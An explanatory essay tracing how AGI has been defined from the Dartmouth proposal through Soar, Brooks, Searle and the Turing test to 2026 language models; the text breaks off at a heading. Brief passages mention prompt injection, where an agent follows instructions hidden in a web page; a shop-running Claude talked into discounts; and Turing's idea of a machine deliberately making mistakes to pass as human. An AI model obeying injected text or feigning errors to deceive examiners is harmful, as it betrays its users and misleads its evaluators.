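# How definitions of artificial general intelligence have changed since 1990

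## What does it mean to call a machine generally intelligent?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for a machine that can do, or learn to do, a wide range of intellectual tasks at about human level or above. Researchers contrast it with narrow AI, which works well only on the kind of task it was built for, such as playing chess. They do not agree on a more precise definition. According to *Artificial general intelligence*, a reference page from the engineering body IEEE, there is no agreed test for whether a system qualifies. Two technology executives could therefore declare in September 2026 that AGI was here without naming a definition or a test, as the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out.

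The goal of building generally intelligent machines is as old as the field of AI. In August 1955, four researchers proposed a two-month study for ten people at Dartmouth College. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) was based on the conjecture that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely "that a machine can be made to simulate it". The researchers wanted machines to use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought computers might be too slow, but saw a bigger obstacle in that nobody knew how to write programs that made full use of them. Later definitions of AGI keep returning to these abilities, but the proposal does not specify how much of each would be enough.

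The goal has gone by several names. "Machine intelligence" is an old, loose term that fits the question the mathematician Alan Turing raised in 1950. The term "AGI" did not exist then, as Johnson notes in an article for the University of California. "Strong AI", in the sense the philosopher John Searle gave it in 1980, is the claim that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. "Human-level AI" means an AI that matches people across the range of their intellectual abilities, and it was the usual phrase before "AGI" spread. "AGI" caught on in the early 2000s among researchers who thought the field had lost sight of its original aim. Many writers now use "human-level AI" and "AGI" interchangeably.

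### Breadth and level

In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, the science journalist George Musser (2026) distinguishes how well a machine performs a task from how many kinds of task it can attempt, which everyday talk about intelligence treats as the same thing. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, since it multiplies faster and more reliably than any person but can only do arithmetic. The first large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, were weak but general. They wrote clumsily and made silly mistakes, but they could attempt a poem, a translation or a summary when asked.

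*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) gave the two dimensions the names that much of the later literature uses. Performance, or depth, is how a system compares with people on a given task. Generality, or breadth, is how many kinds of task it can do to a chosen standard. Morris and colleagues are stricter than Musser about calculators, which they do not count as AI. Their example of a superhuman narrow system is AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins better than the world's top scientists. Gaining depth does not give a system breadth, so a chess program can improve for decades and still be unable to read a letter.

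The two dimensions are separate, but they can't be measured quite independently, because nobody can count the tasks a system has mastered before deciding what mastery is. In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) address this by using difficulty to define generality and capability. Every agent with limited resources fails at some tasks, so they define generality as comprehensive success up to some level of difficulty, and capability as the level of difficulty the agent reaches. An agent that solves all the easy problems and none of the hard ones is highly general but not very capable. One that solves some very hard problems but fails at easy ones may be more capable but is less general.

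Morris and colleagues classify systems as either narrow or general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel find this division too crude. Their paper, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), uses five levels of generality, with the highest reserved for a system that can do every human cognitive task in every domain.

Most of the evidence in the present dispute comes from language models. A language model is a neural network, which is a very large set of adjustable numbers. Developers run enormous quantities of text through it and repeatedly adjust the numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next word. They usually then train it further to follow instructions, reason through problems and use tools such as a search engine. Nobody types in the rules of grammar or a list of facts. In the 1980s, by contrast, the builders of "expert systems"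 interviewed specialists, turned what they heard into if-then rules, and entered the rules by hand. The finished program might do well in its own subject, but it was useless in another until somebody wrote new rules. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) treats this as the typical sign of narrow AI, which people have to reprogram or reconfigure even when the context changes only a little.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that text prediction is special among tasks that look narrow, because predicting the next word well takes a good deal of knowledge about the world as well as grammar.

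### Four choices behind every definition

Two short definitions show where the disagreements come from. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". (A newer statement of the company's principles, Altman's *Our principles* (2026), keeps AGI in the mission but does not define it.) *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), a paper with thirty-three authors, defines an AGI as a machine that at least matches a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each.

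*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) points out that one-line definitions like these don't specify which humans, which tasks or what conditions they refer to. Whoever writes a definition must specify what to measure, whom to compare the machine with, how broad its abilities must be and who decides, or leave readers to fill in those details.

People disagree most about what to measure. Turing proposed judging machines by their conversation. Others count the tasks a machine can do, or consider whether it can learn new ones or how much paid work it could take over. Searle's strong AI depends on inner processes, so a computer might give all the right answers and still not qualify. Morris and colleagues want to leave processes out. They argue that scientists have no agreed way to find out whether a machine is conscious, and that what a system can do is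 easier to measure and more important for its effects on the world. Their approach is sensible for anyone worried about effects, but it doesn't address whether the machine understands anything.

OpenAI measures general intelligence by paid work. Hendrycks and colleagues measure it by mental abilities, which they list using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed from about a century of test results. They divide general intelligence into ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and give each a tenth of the total score. Aguilera Briones argues that rival definitions of this kind measure different quantities, rather than giving different estimates of the same one.

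Definitions that compare machines with humans also differ on which humans to use. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that "human-level" is not a fixed standard, because people differ in schooling, culture and available tools, and there is no agreed way to combine their abilities. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul et al., 2025) collects definitions with widely varying standards. The philosopher David Chalmers requires an AI at least as intelligent as an average human, while the entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman and his co-author Michael Bhaskar require one that outperforms the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) suggests a standard between these two, based on a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, working under the same conditions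 as the machine.

Morris and colleagues compare a system only with people who have the skill in question. Most adults speak no Finnish, so a machine that knows forty words of it knows more Finnish than most people, but it is far less capable than the median person who translates from Finnish.

A human yardstick can also be oddly low. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) imagines a company that unveils a human-level AI which cannot multiply 317 by 913. The makers explain that most people can't either. (The answer is 289,421, and any calculator will give it.)

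Hendrycks and colleagues' definition is more exact than OpenAI's about which humans a machine is compared with. They mean one well-educated person, not the pooled knowledge of all such people. OpenAI's charter refers only to "humans", without specifying whether these are people who do the job for a living, who are much harder to outperform than people chosen at random.

Majumdar sets out a dilemma about how broad a general intelligence must be. If it must solve every problem, it cannot exist, because mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can solve certain problems, such as telling for every possible computer program whether it will ever stop. If it must solve only a limited set of problems, then whether a machine qualifies depends on which problems are chosen. Majumdar concludes that a claim of AGI has no definite meaning until someone specifies the tasks, how often each comes up,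 the measure of success and the resources allowed. This is a good argument for specifying the tasks, but it does not show that all lists of tasks are equally arbitrary, since a list of what ordinary adults can do is clearly more interesting than a random one.

The lists differ most visibly on physical work. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, proposed that a machine should go into a stranger's house and make a cup of coffee, which requires a robot. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out motor skills. OpenAI's phrase covers "most" valuable work, but it doesn't specify whether to count jobs, hours or wages, or how to treat manual jobs such as plumbing. "Most" also allows a machine to be very bad at some occupations. The ten-part score is stricter, because a system needs full marks in every ability to reach 100%. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5, an OpenAI model released in 2025,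 a total of 57%, with all ten points for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories.

Proposals differ on who decides whether a machine qualifies. Turing left it to a human judge. Hendrycks and colleagues write that anybody can check by hand whether an AI solves their tasks, and Burnell and colleagues want an independent third party to audit both the tasks and the results. OpenAI's charter doesn't specify a judge. Aguilera Briones thinks the choice of judge matters as much as the wording. When a company may profit from a particular verdict, its definition is suspect as a public standard, though not false for that reason, like a safety rule written by the firm that has to obey it.

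The same machine can therefore meet one definition and fail another. A system might do most office and factory work better than the people now paid for it, but retain nothing from one day to the next and rely on written notes. It could satisfy OpenAI's definition but would fail the one from Hendrycks and colleagues. A system with exactly the abilities of one educated adult would pass their definition, though it would outperform hardly any surgeons or tax lawyers. They accept this and say they are defining human-level AI, not "economy-level AI".

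### Conditions, tests and proxies

Much of the argument over AGI depends on the difference between necessary and sufficient conditions. A necessary condition is one that a machine must meet to count as generally intelligent, while a sufficient condition is enough by itself. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson wrote in 2005, in a passage that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues quote, that real human-level AI would necessarily imply that machines could do most of the tasks people do for pay. This makes the ability to do those tasks a necessary condition for human-level AI, but not a sufficient one, because thousands of narrow programs, one for each task, might automate the same jobs between them. Nilsson recognized this and argued for building general-purpose systems that people could teach instead of narrow programs for each task.

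The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has proposed five tasks for testing whether a system is an AGI, among them understanding a film, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing a 10,000-line program without bugs. Morris and colleagues reply that failing some of these may show that a system is not an AGI, but it is unclear that passing them would show that it is one. In their view, a critic needs only tasks that people can typically do and the machine cannot to refute a claim of generality, but no finite list of tasks is strictly enough to establish one. They suggest letting testers keep adding new tasks, on the grounds that if the system keeps passing, any undiscovered failures will eventually be too peculiar to matter. They do not expect the pass mark to be 100%, since people's abilities are also uneven and people still count as generally intelligent.

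An operational test is a criterion stated as a procedure that anyone can carry out and score. People who disagree about the nature of intelligence can still agree on the result. But the score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what one wants to know, and the two can differ. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American, for *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* (2024), that a machine that scores well on a human exam will not necessarily be able to do what a person with that score could do. A law graduate who passes the bar exam can almost certainly also follow a conversation with a client and remember it the next week, so examiners never had to test for those abilities.

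Most of the evidence about present systems comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Benchmarks can mislead in a few known ways. The questions may have been in the training data, which is why Burnell and colleagues want test sets that stay private. A task meant to measure one ability may depend on another, which psychologists call a failure of construct validity. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) also summarizes the AI researcher François Chollet's argument that benchmarks measure skill and not intelligence, since developers can produce skill at almost anything with enough training data. Marcus correctly notes in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (2026) that benchmark success does not by itself entail general intelligence. But high scores on problems the developers have never seen are still evidence of it,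 and better evidence than high scores on a public exam.

Testers also have to decide which parts of a system to test. Companies now sell language models together with search engines, tools for running code and sometimes other models, and outsiders often cannot separate the parts. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole package in the form its users will get. They admit that this has an awkward result, similar to concluding that people become more intelligent when they are given a calculator.

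## What did AI researchers of the 1980s and 1990s mean by general intelligence?

Researchers in the 1980s had no broadly capable machine to test, so most wrote about what such a machine would have to contain. They rarely treated general intelligence as a separate subject. In a 2018 essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks recalled that everyone in the field was ultimately after general human intelligence, however narrow their results looked. Researchers wrote programs that stacked imaginary wooden blocks because they hoped the lessons would carry over to harder problems. John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", stated the goal explicitly in a lecture draft, *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* (1971), where he asked for "a general artificial intelligence that can tackle any problem doable by a human".

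### Newell and Simon's symbol systems

The best-known theory of what a general intelligence must contain came from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. Their 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, described a kind of machine they called a physical symbol system. A symbol is a physical pattern that can form part of a larger expression, as a word forms part of a sentence. The machine also has processes that create, change, copy and destroy expressions.

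Two further abilities, designation and interpretation, connect the patterns to objects and processes. An expression designates an object if a machine that has the expression can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. For example, a file name designates a file because a program that has the name can open the file. A machine interprets an expression if the expression designates a process and the machine can carry out that process, as a computer does with a stored instruction. Newell and Simon added that a symbol may stand for any expression, and that there is practically no limit to how many expressions the machine can hold. They remarked that all general-purpose computers closely resemble their definition.

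They hypothesized that machines of this kind have "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Necessary" meant that anything with general intelligence, including a person, will turn out on analysis to be such a system. "Sufficient" meant that people could organize any large enough symbol system so that it showed general intelligence. An office computer's lack of general intelligence therefore doesn't disprove the hypothesis, since nobody has organized it in the right way. "General intelligent action" meant action with the same scope as a human being's. In any real situation, the machine's behavior should suit its own ends and adapt to the demands of the environment, "within some limits of speed and complexity" that they did not specify.

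Newell and Simon compared their hypothesis to the germ theory of disease, which helps doctors know what kind of cause to look for and is useful even though many diseases have other causes. They said their hypothesis could be false. It is stronger than the familiar claim that a computer can carry out any exactly specified process, because it is about how an intelligent machine is organized.

### Soar and the knowledge level

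In 1980 Newell proposed a way to describe an intelligent system without mentioning symbols. Engineers already described computers at several levels, from electrons through circuits and bits up to the symbols in a program. In *The Knowledge Level*, Newell (1981) added a level above these, at which an observer considers only what a system knows and what its goals are. One law governs behavior at this level: if the system knows that an action will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. People use the same law to predict each other's behavior. Someone who knows that a friend wants to catch the eight o'clock bus can predict where the friend will be at eight without knowing any neuroscience.

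Rosenbloom, Newell and Laird turned this into a definition in *Towards the Knowledge Level in Soar* (1989). A system is intelligent to the degree that it behaves as the law predicts, using everything it knows whenever that would help. It is general to the degree that it can handle many goals, many kinds of knowledge and many kinds of interaction with its surroundings. By this definition, a tic-tac-toe program that never makes a mistake would be highly intelligent but hardly general. They accepted that no physical machine could be perfectly intelligent over a wide range of goals, because it would have to make decisions with limited time and memory. Morris and colleagues made a similar distinction between performance and generality in 2023.

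The definition is hard to apply because a tester has to find out what a machine knows separately from what it does. A chatbot that answers a question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another may have the knowledge but fail to use it, or it may lack the knowledge.

In the early 1980s, Newell, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom began building a program called Soar, which they intended as a general system. They wanted it to work on every kind of task from the routine to the very difficult, use every problem-solving method those tasks required, and learn about all aspects of the tasks and its own performance. Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom (1987) explained the program's method in *Soar* with the eight puzzle, in which a player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three board. Each arrangement of the tiles is a state, and each legal move is an operator that turns one state into another.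 Soar searches for a sequence of moves from the starting state to the desired one, and it treats every other task as a search of the same form.

At each step, Soar's stored if-then rules supply preferences among the possible moves. If the preferences don't settle the choice, Soar reaches an impasse and automatically creates a subgoal to resolve it, perhaps by trying each move and evaluating the result. Once the impasse is resolved, Soar stores a new rule that summarizes the work, so that it can choose directly the next time. The researchers called this chunking, and it was Soar's only way of learning.

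By 1987 Soar had run thirteen toy puzzles, a few routine tasks and partial copies of larger programs. The most ambitious copy reproduced about a quarter of the abilities of R1, a commercial expert system that configured computers for the Digital Equipment Corporation. Laird and colleagues wrote that Soar still lacked significant parts of general intelligence, including the ability to plan deliberately, take on a new task without a programmer, learn by reading, and interact with the outside world. Two years later, Rosenbloom and colleagues judged that Soar adequately handled knowledge of how to do things, but that significant questions remained about its memory for events and facts. Researchers have since added separate memories for each, according to *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022).

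Newell used Soar as the main example in his 1990 book, *Unified Theories of Cognition*. Psychologists then had separate theories for short-term memory, reading and solving puzzles, and Newell wanted a single set of mechanisms that would explain them all. Laird and Rosenbloom (1992), in *In Pursuit of Mind*, admitted that Soar was "in many ways a weak vessel" for this purpose, partly because it could interact so little with its environment. Newell held that a unified theory had to cover a certain range of human abilities before anyone should ask whether it was the best one.

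### Seven requirements for an intelligent system

Raj Reddy, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave a shorter statement of Newell's requirements in a presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. The address, Reddy (1988), in *Foundations and Grand Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, is better known for the achievements it set as targets for the field. Its list of what an intelligent system must do has seven items:

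1. operate in real time
2. exploit vast amounts of knowledge
3. tolerate errors and unexpected or unknown input
4. use symbols and abstractions
5. communicate in natural language
6. learn from its environment
7. show adaptive, goal-directed behavior.

Newell's own lists, published in 1980 and 1990, had thirteen items each. They also covered self-awareness, growth from infancy, and whether evolution could have produced the system and a brain could run it, all of which matter to a theory of the human mind. Reddy's seven items are closer to a specification for a machine, and testers can check nearly all of them by observing the machine's behavior.

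Rosenbloom and colleagues had a good objection to such lists. Nobody had derived the items from a theory, so nobody could tell whether a newly discovered form of learning was essential to general intelligence or "just an interesting oddity". A list might also leave out an entire category of ability without anyone noticing. Another weakness of Reddy's list is that he didn't specify how much of each ability is required, so a thermostat counts as operating in real time and a spelling checker counts as tolerating errors.

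### McCarthy, Minsky and Nilsson

McCarthy thought the main sign that AI lacked generality was that programmers often had to rewrite a whole program to make a small addition to what it was supposed to do. In *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy (1986) called the problem "almost as unsolved as ever" after fifteen years of new ideas. The General Problem Solver, which Newell and Simon began in 1957, treated every problem as turning one expression into another by fixed rules. McCarthy thought it had failed as a general method because most problems don't take that form.

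McCarthy proposed a database of common-sense facts that any program could consult. It would cover topics like what happens when a robot moves an object, what people know about their families, and how buying and selling work. The facts had to be independent of any one use. For example, someone who knows that colliding objects make a noise can use that fact to make a noise, to avoid making one, or to explain why there wasn't one.

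The expert systems of the time lacked general intelligence. MYCIN, which diagnosed bacterial infections, could not represent that bacteria are organisms that grow in the body. McCarthy used canned food as an example, with the rule that a sealed container is sterile if every bacterium in it is dead. A program that can apply this rule only to particular bacteria, one at a time, cannot work out that heating the container kills them all at once.

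Writing the facts down in logic was harder than it looked. Birds can fly, except for penguins, dead birds, birds with their feet in concrete, and any number of other exceptions. Logicians found ways to state that a bird flies unless something is abnormal, but McCarthy found that a critic could still always think of a wider context in which an axiom failed. In a later lecture, *The Logic and Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence* (1988), McCarthy described the goal of AI as machines more capable than humans at problems requiring intelligence, and judged it "probably far off".

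Language models can do much of what McCarthy wanted, though not by his method. A chatbot can explain why canning works, and a user can change what it does by adding a sentence in English. But nobody wrote the model's knowledge as axioms, and nobody can inspect that knowledge one item at a time, as they could have done with McCarthy's database.

Marvin Minsky, who also co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal, doubted that any one method would produce general intelligence. His 1986 book, *The Society of Mind*, describes the mind as many small processes, each too simple to be intelligent by itself. When a child builds a tower of blocks, one process starts the tower, another adds blocks and another decides when to stop. The process that adds blocks depends on others that find a block, grasp it and put it in place. Minsky thought that people were intelligent because they had so many different processes,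 and that there was no single principle to discover. He also suggested in the book that "intelligence" is our name for the mental processes we don't yet understand. If that is right, no criterion for intelligence can last, because a process stops counting as intelligence once it is explained.

The success of language models is evidence against Minsky's view as advice to engineers, because training to predict text produced a wide range of abilities that nobody had built separately. It is weaker evidence against his view as a description of minds, because the trained network may well contain many different mechanisms even though one procedure produced them all.

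In a 1983 address, *Artificial Intelligence Prepares for 2001*, Nils Nilsson proposed building a "computer individual", a system that would exist continuously and accumulate experience. A typical AI program of the period ran for one experiment and kept nothing afterward, and the other researchers mostly did not address this lack of continuity. On Nilsson's view, a program that solves many kinds of problem but starts afresh on each run still lacks the continuing experience that every person has.

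### Brooks's robots

Brooks disagreed with Newell, Simon and McCarthy about where AI research should start. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) and *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), he argued that intelligence has to develop in a body that senses and acts in the real world. His evidence was the timing of evolution: single-celled life appeared about three and a half billion years ago and insects about 450 million years ago, while people have been writing for only about five thousand years. Brooks inferred that moving around and staying alive in a changing world must be the hard part, and that language and expert knowledge are fairly simple once a creature can do that.

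Brooks built his robots' control systems in layers. The lowest layer kept the robot from bumping into things, the next made it wander, and the one above that sent it toward places it detected in the distance. Each layer connected sensors to motors directly, without relying on a central model of the world. One robot, called Herbert, went around the offices at MIT collecting empty soda cans. The part that found a can drove the robot into position but sent no message to the arm, which began to reach when it detected that the wheels had stopped. Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model, which a robot can consult by looking.

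This was a fair criticism of programs that received neat typed descriptions of wooden blocks. The evolutionary argument is weaker, because it shows what took natural selection a long time, and engineers can start from different materials. Brooks's own side of the field also struggled. In the 2018 essay, he conceded that researchers still could not reproduce much of the behavior of a worm with 302 nerve cells, although they knew how all the cells were connected.

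### Searle's Chinese room

Brooks and Newell disagreed about how to build an intelligent machine, but both would have recognized one by what it did. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle asked whether a program that behaved intelligently also understood anything. Researchers at Yale had written programs that answered questions about short stories, including questions whose answers the stories left unstated. Some people concluded that the programs literally understood the stories. That conclusion was an example of strong AI, which Searle set out to refute. He did not object to weak AI, the use of computers as a tool for studying the mind.

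Searle argues against strong AI with a thought experiment. He imagines that he, knowing no Chinese, is locked in a room with a large stock of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes of the characters, follows the rules, and passes out other characters, which are excellent answers. The people outside think they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker. Searle has done everything a computer does when it runs a program, but he hasn't understood a word, so he concludes that running the program is not enough for understanding.

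Many computer scientists gave what Searle called the systems reply. They argued that the man in the room is only one part of a larger system, like the processor in a computer, and that the understanding belongs to the whole system, which includes the rulebook and the stored characters. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rulebook, do all the work in his head and walk about outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

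Defenders of the systems reply answer that the memorized rules could amount to a second mind using the same brain, and that the man might know no more about its thoughts than about the workings of his liver. Searle found this absurd, but the thought experiment does not rule it out. It does show that good answers do not logically guarantee understanding.

Searle also considered a reply that sounds like Brooks's view, in which the program controls a robot with cameras and limbs. He answered that some of the characters entering the room would then come from a camera, and some of those leaving it would move a motor, but the man inside would not know this and would understand no more than before. A robot could therefore fully meet Brooks's standard and still not have a mind by Searle's.

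Strong AI is a claim about minds, so it is a poor synonym for AGI, although later writers have often used it as one. A machine could do every human job without having a mind, and a dog probably has a mind but can't do most human jobs.

### The seven requirements in 2025 and 2026

Systems of 2025 and 2026 easily meet some of the seven requirements, most clearly natural language. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 ten out of ten for reading and writing and nine out of ten for general knowledge. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released the same year as GPT-5, on about 36 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. No expert system held anything comparable. GPT-5 did worse at using its knowledge reliably, scoring four out of ten for memory retrieval, which includes not making facts up.

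Language models also handle abstractions well. In July 2025, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, writing their proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. But they may not use symbols in the way Newell and Simon meant. The words that go in and come out are symbols, but in between, the network multiplies long lists of numbers, and no single number has to stand for anything. The network does run on a computer, and every computer is a symbol system, but Newell and Simon meant their hypothesis to apply to the organization of the intelligent system itself. If researchers find that trained networks contain something that works like symbols, the hypothesis will survive. Otherwise, language models will be the best evidence so far that intelligence doesn't require a symbol system.

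Some AI systems now operate in real time, but others do not. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, answered spoken questions in about a third of a second on average, which is close to the usual gap between human speakers. Waymo's driverless taxis carry passengers through city traffic, which requires timely decisions. But the models that are best at hard problems may take many minutes to answer, and Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 only three points out of ten for speed. None of these systems can both drive a taxi and write a proof, so this evidence does not show the single system with the whole range of abilities that Newell had in mind when he asked for a unified theory.

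AI systems tolerate some kinds of flawed input better than others. Chatbots cope with misspellings, half-finished sentences and mixed languages that would have stopped any program of the 1980s, but they can be misled by details that a person would ignore. *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev et al., 2025) found that adding an irrelevant remark to a mathematics problem, such as the fact that cats sleep for most of their lives, could more than double a model's chance of a wrong answer. Hostile input is a more serious problem, because an attacker can hide instructions in a web page and an AI agent that reads the page may follow them. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that this kind of attack was unlikely ever to be completely solved.

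There is good evidence of adaptive, goal-directed behavior in AI models, along with some strange failures. In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described having sixteen copies of the company's Claude model write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Over nearly two thousand sessions, they used test results to decide what to fix next and produced about 100,000 lines of code that could compile the core of the Linux operating system. An earlier Claude model had done less well in the spring of 2025, when it ran a small store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It found suppliers and took requests, but it also sold metal cubes at a loss, let employees talk it into discounts, and lost money overall. Newer models did better in a second trial later that year, but employees could still persuade them to consider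 some very odd deals. A shopkeeper's feedback is slower and vaguer than a compiler's tests, and it comes from customers who may be trying to get a bargain.

Learning from the environment is the most disputed of the seven. Developers normally stop adjusting a language model's parameters when its training ends, so conversations with users do not change the model. It can still learn within a conversation. Google reported in 2024 that its Gemini 1.5 model, given a grammar book, a word list and some example sentences, translated English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. Kalamang is a language of western New Guinea with fewer than two hundred speakers, so the model had seen hardly any of it in training. The model loses this ability when the text is no longer in its input. Developers compensate for this by letting models save notes and read them later.

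If learning means using new information to do better, it is reasonable to count this requirement as met. Hendrycks and colleagues don't count it as met, so they gave GPT-5 a zero for long-term memory. A note can preserve a fact or a procedure, but not everything a person gains from practicing the violin for a year. Soar could do almost nothing that a chatbot can, but each time it resolved an impasse, it could add a permanent rule to its own memory.

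Researchers are trying to give language models something similar. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues had a model read a passage, write out its implications, and train on what it had written. They then tested it on questions about the passage without giving it the text. A model trained on the passage alone got 33.5% right, and one that had learned to write good training material for itself got 47%. But as it trained on new passages, it did worse on the earlier ones. This is a well-known weakness of neural networks and the main reason a model can't keep training on whatever it encounters.

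Reddy required a system to learn but did not say how long the learning must last. Current systems meet this requirement within a task, and partly meet it across tasks when they keep notes. They do not yet meet Nilsson's stricter condition that an individual system become more skilled over a long working life.

### Bodies and minds

Language models could write essays before any robot could reliably tidy a kitchen, which is awkward for Brooks's theory because it expected physical abilities to come first. Roboticists now often start with language too. In 2025, the company Physical Intelligence showed robots cleaning kitchens and bedrooms in homes they had not encountered in training. The model that controlled them, π0.5, was built from a network already trained on images and text.

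Someone who agrees with Brooks can reply that people with bodies wrote the text, so the models' knowledge of the world still came from physical experience. That may be true, but it means a machine can acquire such knowledge secondhand. Brooks's position is stronger on physical skill. In a September 2025 essay, he argued that companies training humanoid robots on videos of people would not get human dexterity, because the videos leave out the sense of touch. This would count against a machine's general intelligence only if the definition includes physical work.

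If Searle's argument is sound, it applies to every program, so better performance could not satisfy his condition. Most philosophers still agree with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese. In a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about two-thirds accepted or leaned toward that view, and fewer than one in five thought that the room does understand. Searle held that understanding depends on the causal powers of the brain, and that simulating a brain doesn't produce understanding, just as simulating a rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet. But he never specified which causal powers, so nobody knows how to test a machine for them.

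## What was the Turing test meant to show, and why did many researchers reject it in the 1990s?

Alan Turing wanted to discuss machine intelligence without first settling what thinking is. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) opens with the question "Can machines think?" Turing argued that answering it from the ordinary meanings of "machine" and "think" would amount to taking an opinion poll, which he considered absurd. He asked instead how well a machine could play a certain game.

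### The imitation game

A man, a woman and an interrogator play the game. The interrogator sits in a separate room, knows the other two only as X and Y, and has to work out which is the man. They communicate by typing so that their voices don't reveal who they are. The man tries to make the interrogator guess wrong. The woman tries to help, probably by telling the truth, but the man can also claim to be the woman and tell the interrogator to ignore the other player.

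A machine then takes the man's place. Turing asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often as before. He didn't say clearly whether the machine should pretend to be a woman or just a person, but later in the paper a man plays opposite the machine. Most readers since have taken the game to be a machine against a person, and this version became known as the Turing test.

Turing liked conversation as a test because the interrogator can bring up almost any subject. In his sample exchange, the interrogator asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, a chess move, and the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The player declines to write the sonnet and, after half a minute, gives the sum as 105,621, which is too low by a hundred. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but he later writes that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes, because perfect arithmetic would give it away. The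 conversation is typed so that the players' bodies don't affect the result, and Turing saw little point in giving a thinking machine artificial flesh.

Turing raised one objection that he called very strong. A machine might think in a way quite unlike a person's and lose the game for that reason, just as a person pretending to be a computer would lose because of slow and inaccurate arithmetic. He replied that this objection would not matter if a machine did play well. He therefore treated success in the game as sufficient for intelligence, but not necessary.

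Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers with room for about a billion binary digits would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. He presented these numbers as a conjecture, alongside another about how educated people would use the word "thinking" by the end of the century, but people have often treated them as the pass mark. His criterion was the comparison with the human player. An interrogator who guesses at random is right half the time, so one who is right 70% of the time can still tell the machine from the person to some extent.

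Even experts have confused Turing's forecast with his goal. In their 1995 critique *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, Hayes and Ford report that Turing wanted a machine to succeed 70% of the time in conversations of about ten minutes. That would be a strange target, since a perfect imitation of a person would succeed only about half the time.

Turing expected resistance from people who thought behavior could not demonstrate understanding. The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said in 1949 that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. Turing answered that examiners already use a version of the game, the oral exam, to find out whether a student understands something or has only memorized it. He imagined an examiner asking a sonnet-writing machine whether "a winter's day" would do as well as "a summer's day". The machine replies that nobody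 wants to be compared to a winter's day, and when the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, it explains that the phrase means a typical one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss such answers as a mere trick, like playing a recording, if a machine could keep giving them.

### ELIZA and PARRY

Unlike Turing's examiner, many people who talk to a computer don't listen closely or follow up weak answers. In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a short program that imitates a psychotherapist. Block explains how it works in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. ELIZA searches each sentence for key words and responds to the one it ranks highest. "Father" ranks above "everybody", so a user who types "My father is afraid of everybody" gets a stock reply about fathers. The program also swaps pronouns, turning "You don't agree with me" into a question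 about why the user thinks the program doesn't agree. If it finds no key word, it returns to an earlier remark or uses a stock phrase.

Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to ELIZA in private. Seibel (1992) writes in *Turing Test, Etc* that she knew it was a program.

The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby wrote PARRY, a program that imitates a paranoid patient. In 1972 Colby and colleagues gave psychiatrists transcripts of interviews with PARRY and with real patients, and the psychiatrists did no better than chance at telling them apart. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) repeats the usual explanation that paranoid patients often ignore questions and change the subject, so the program's failures looked like symptoms. Weizenbaum responded with a parody, announcing a model of a patient who never responds, which would run on a typewriter with no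 computer attached.

### The first Loebner contest

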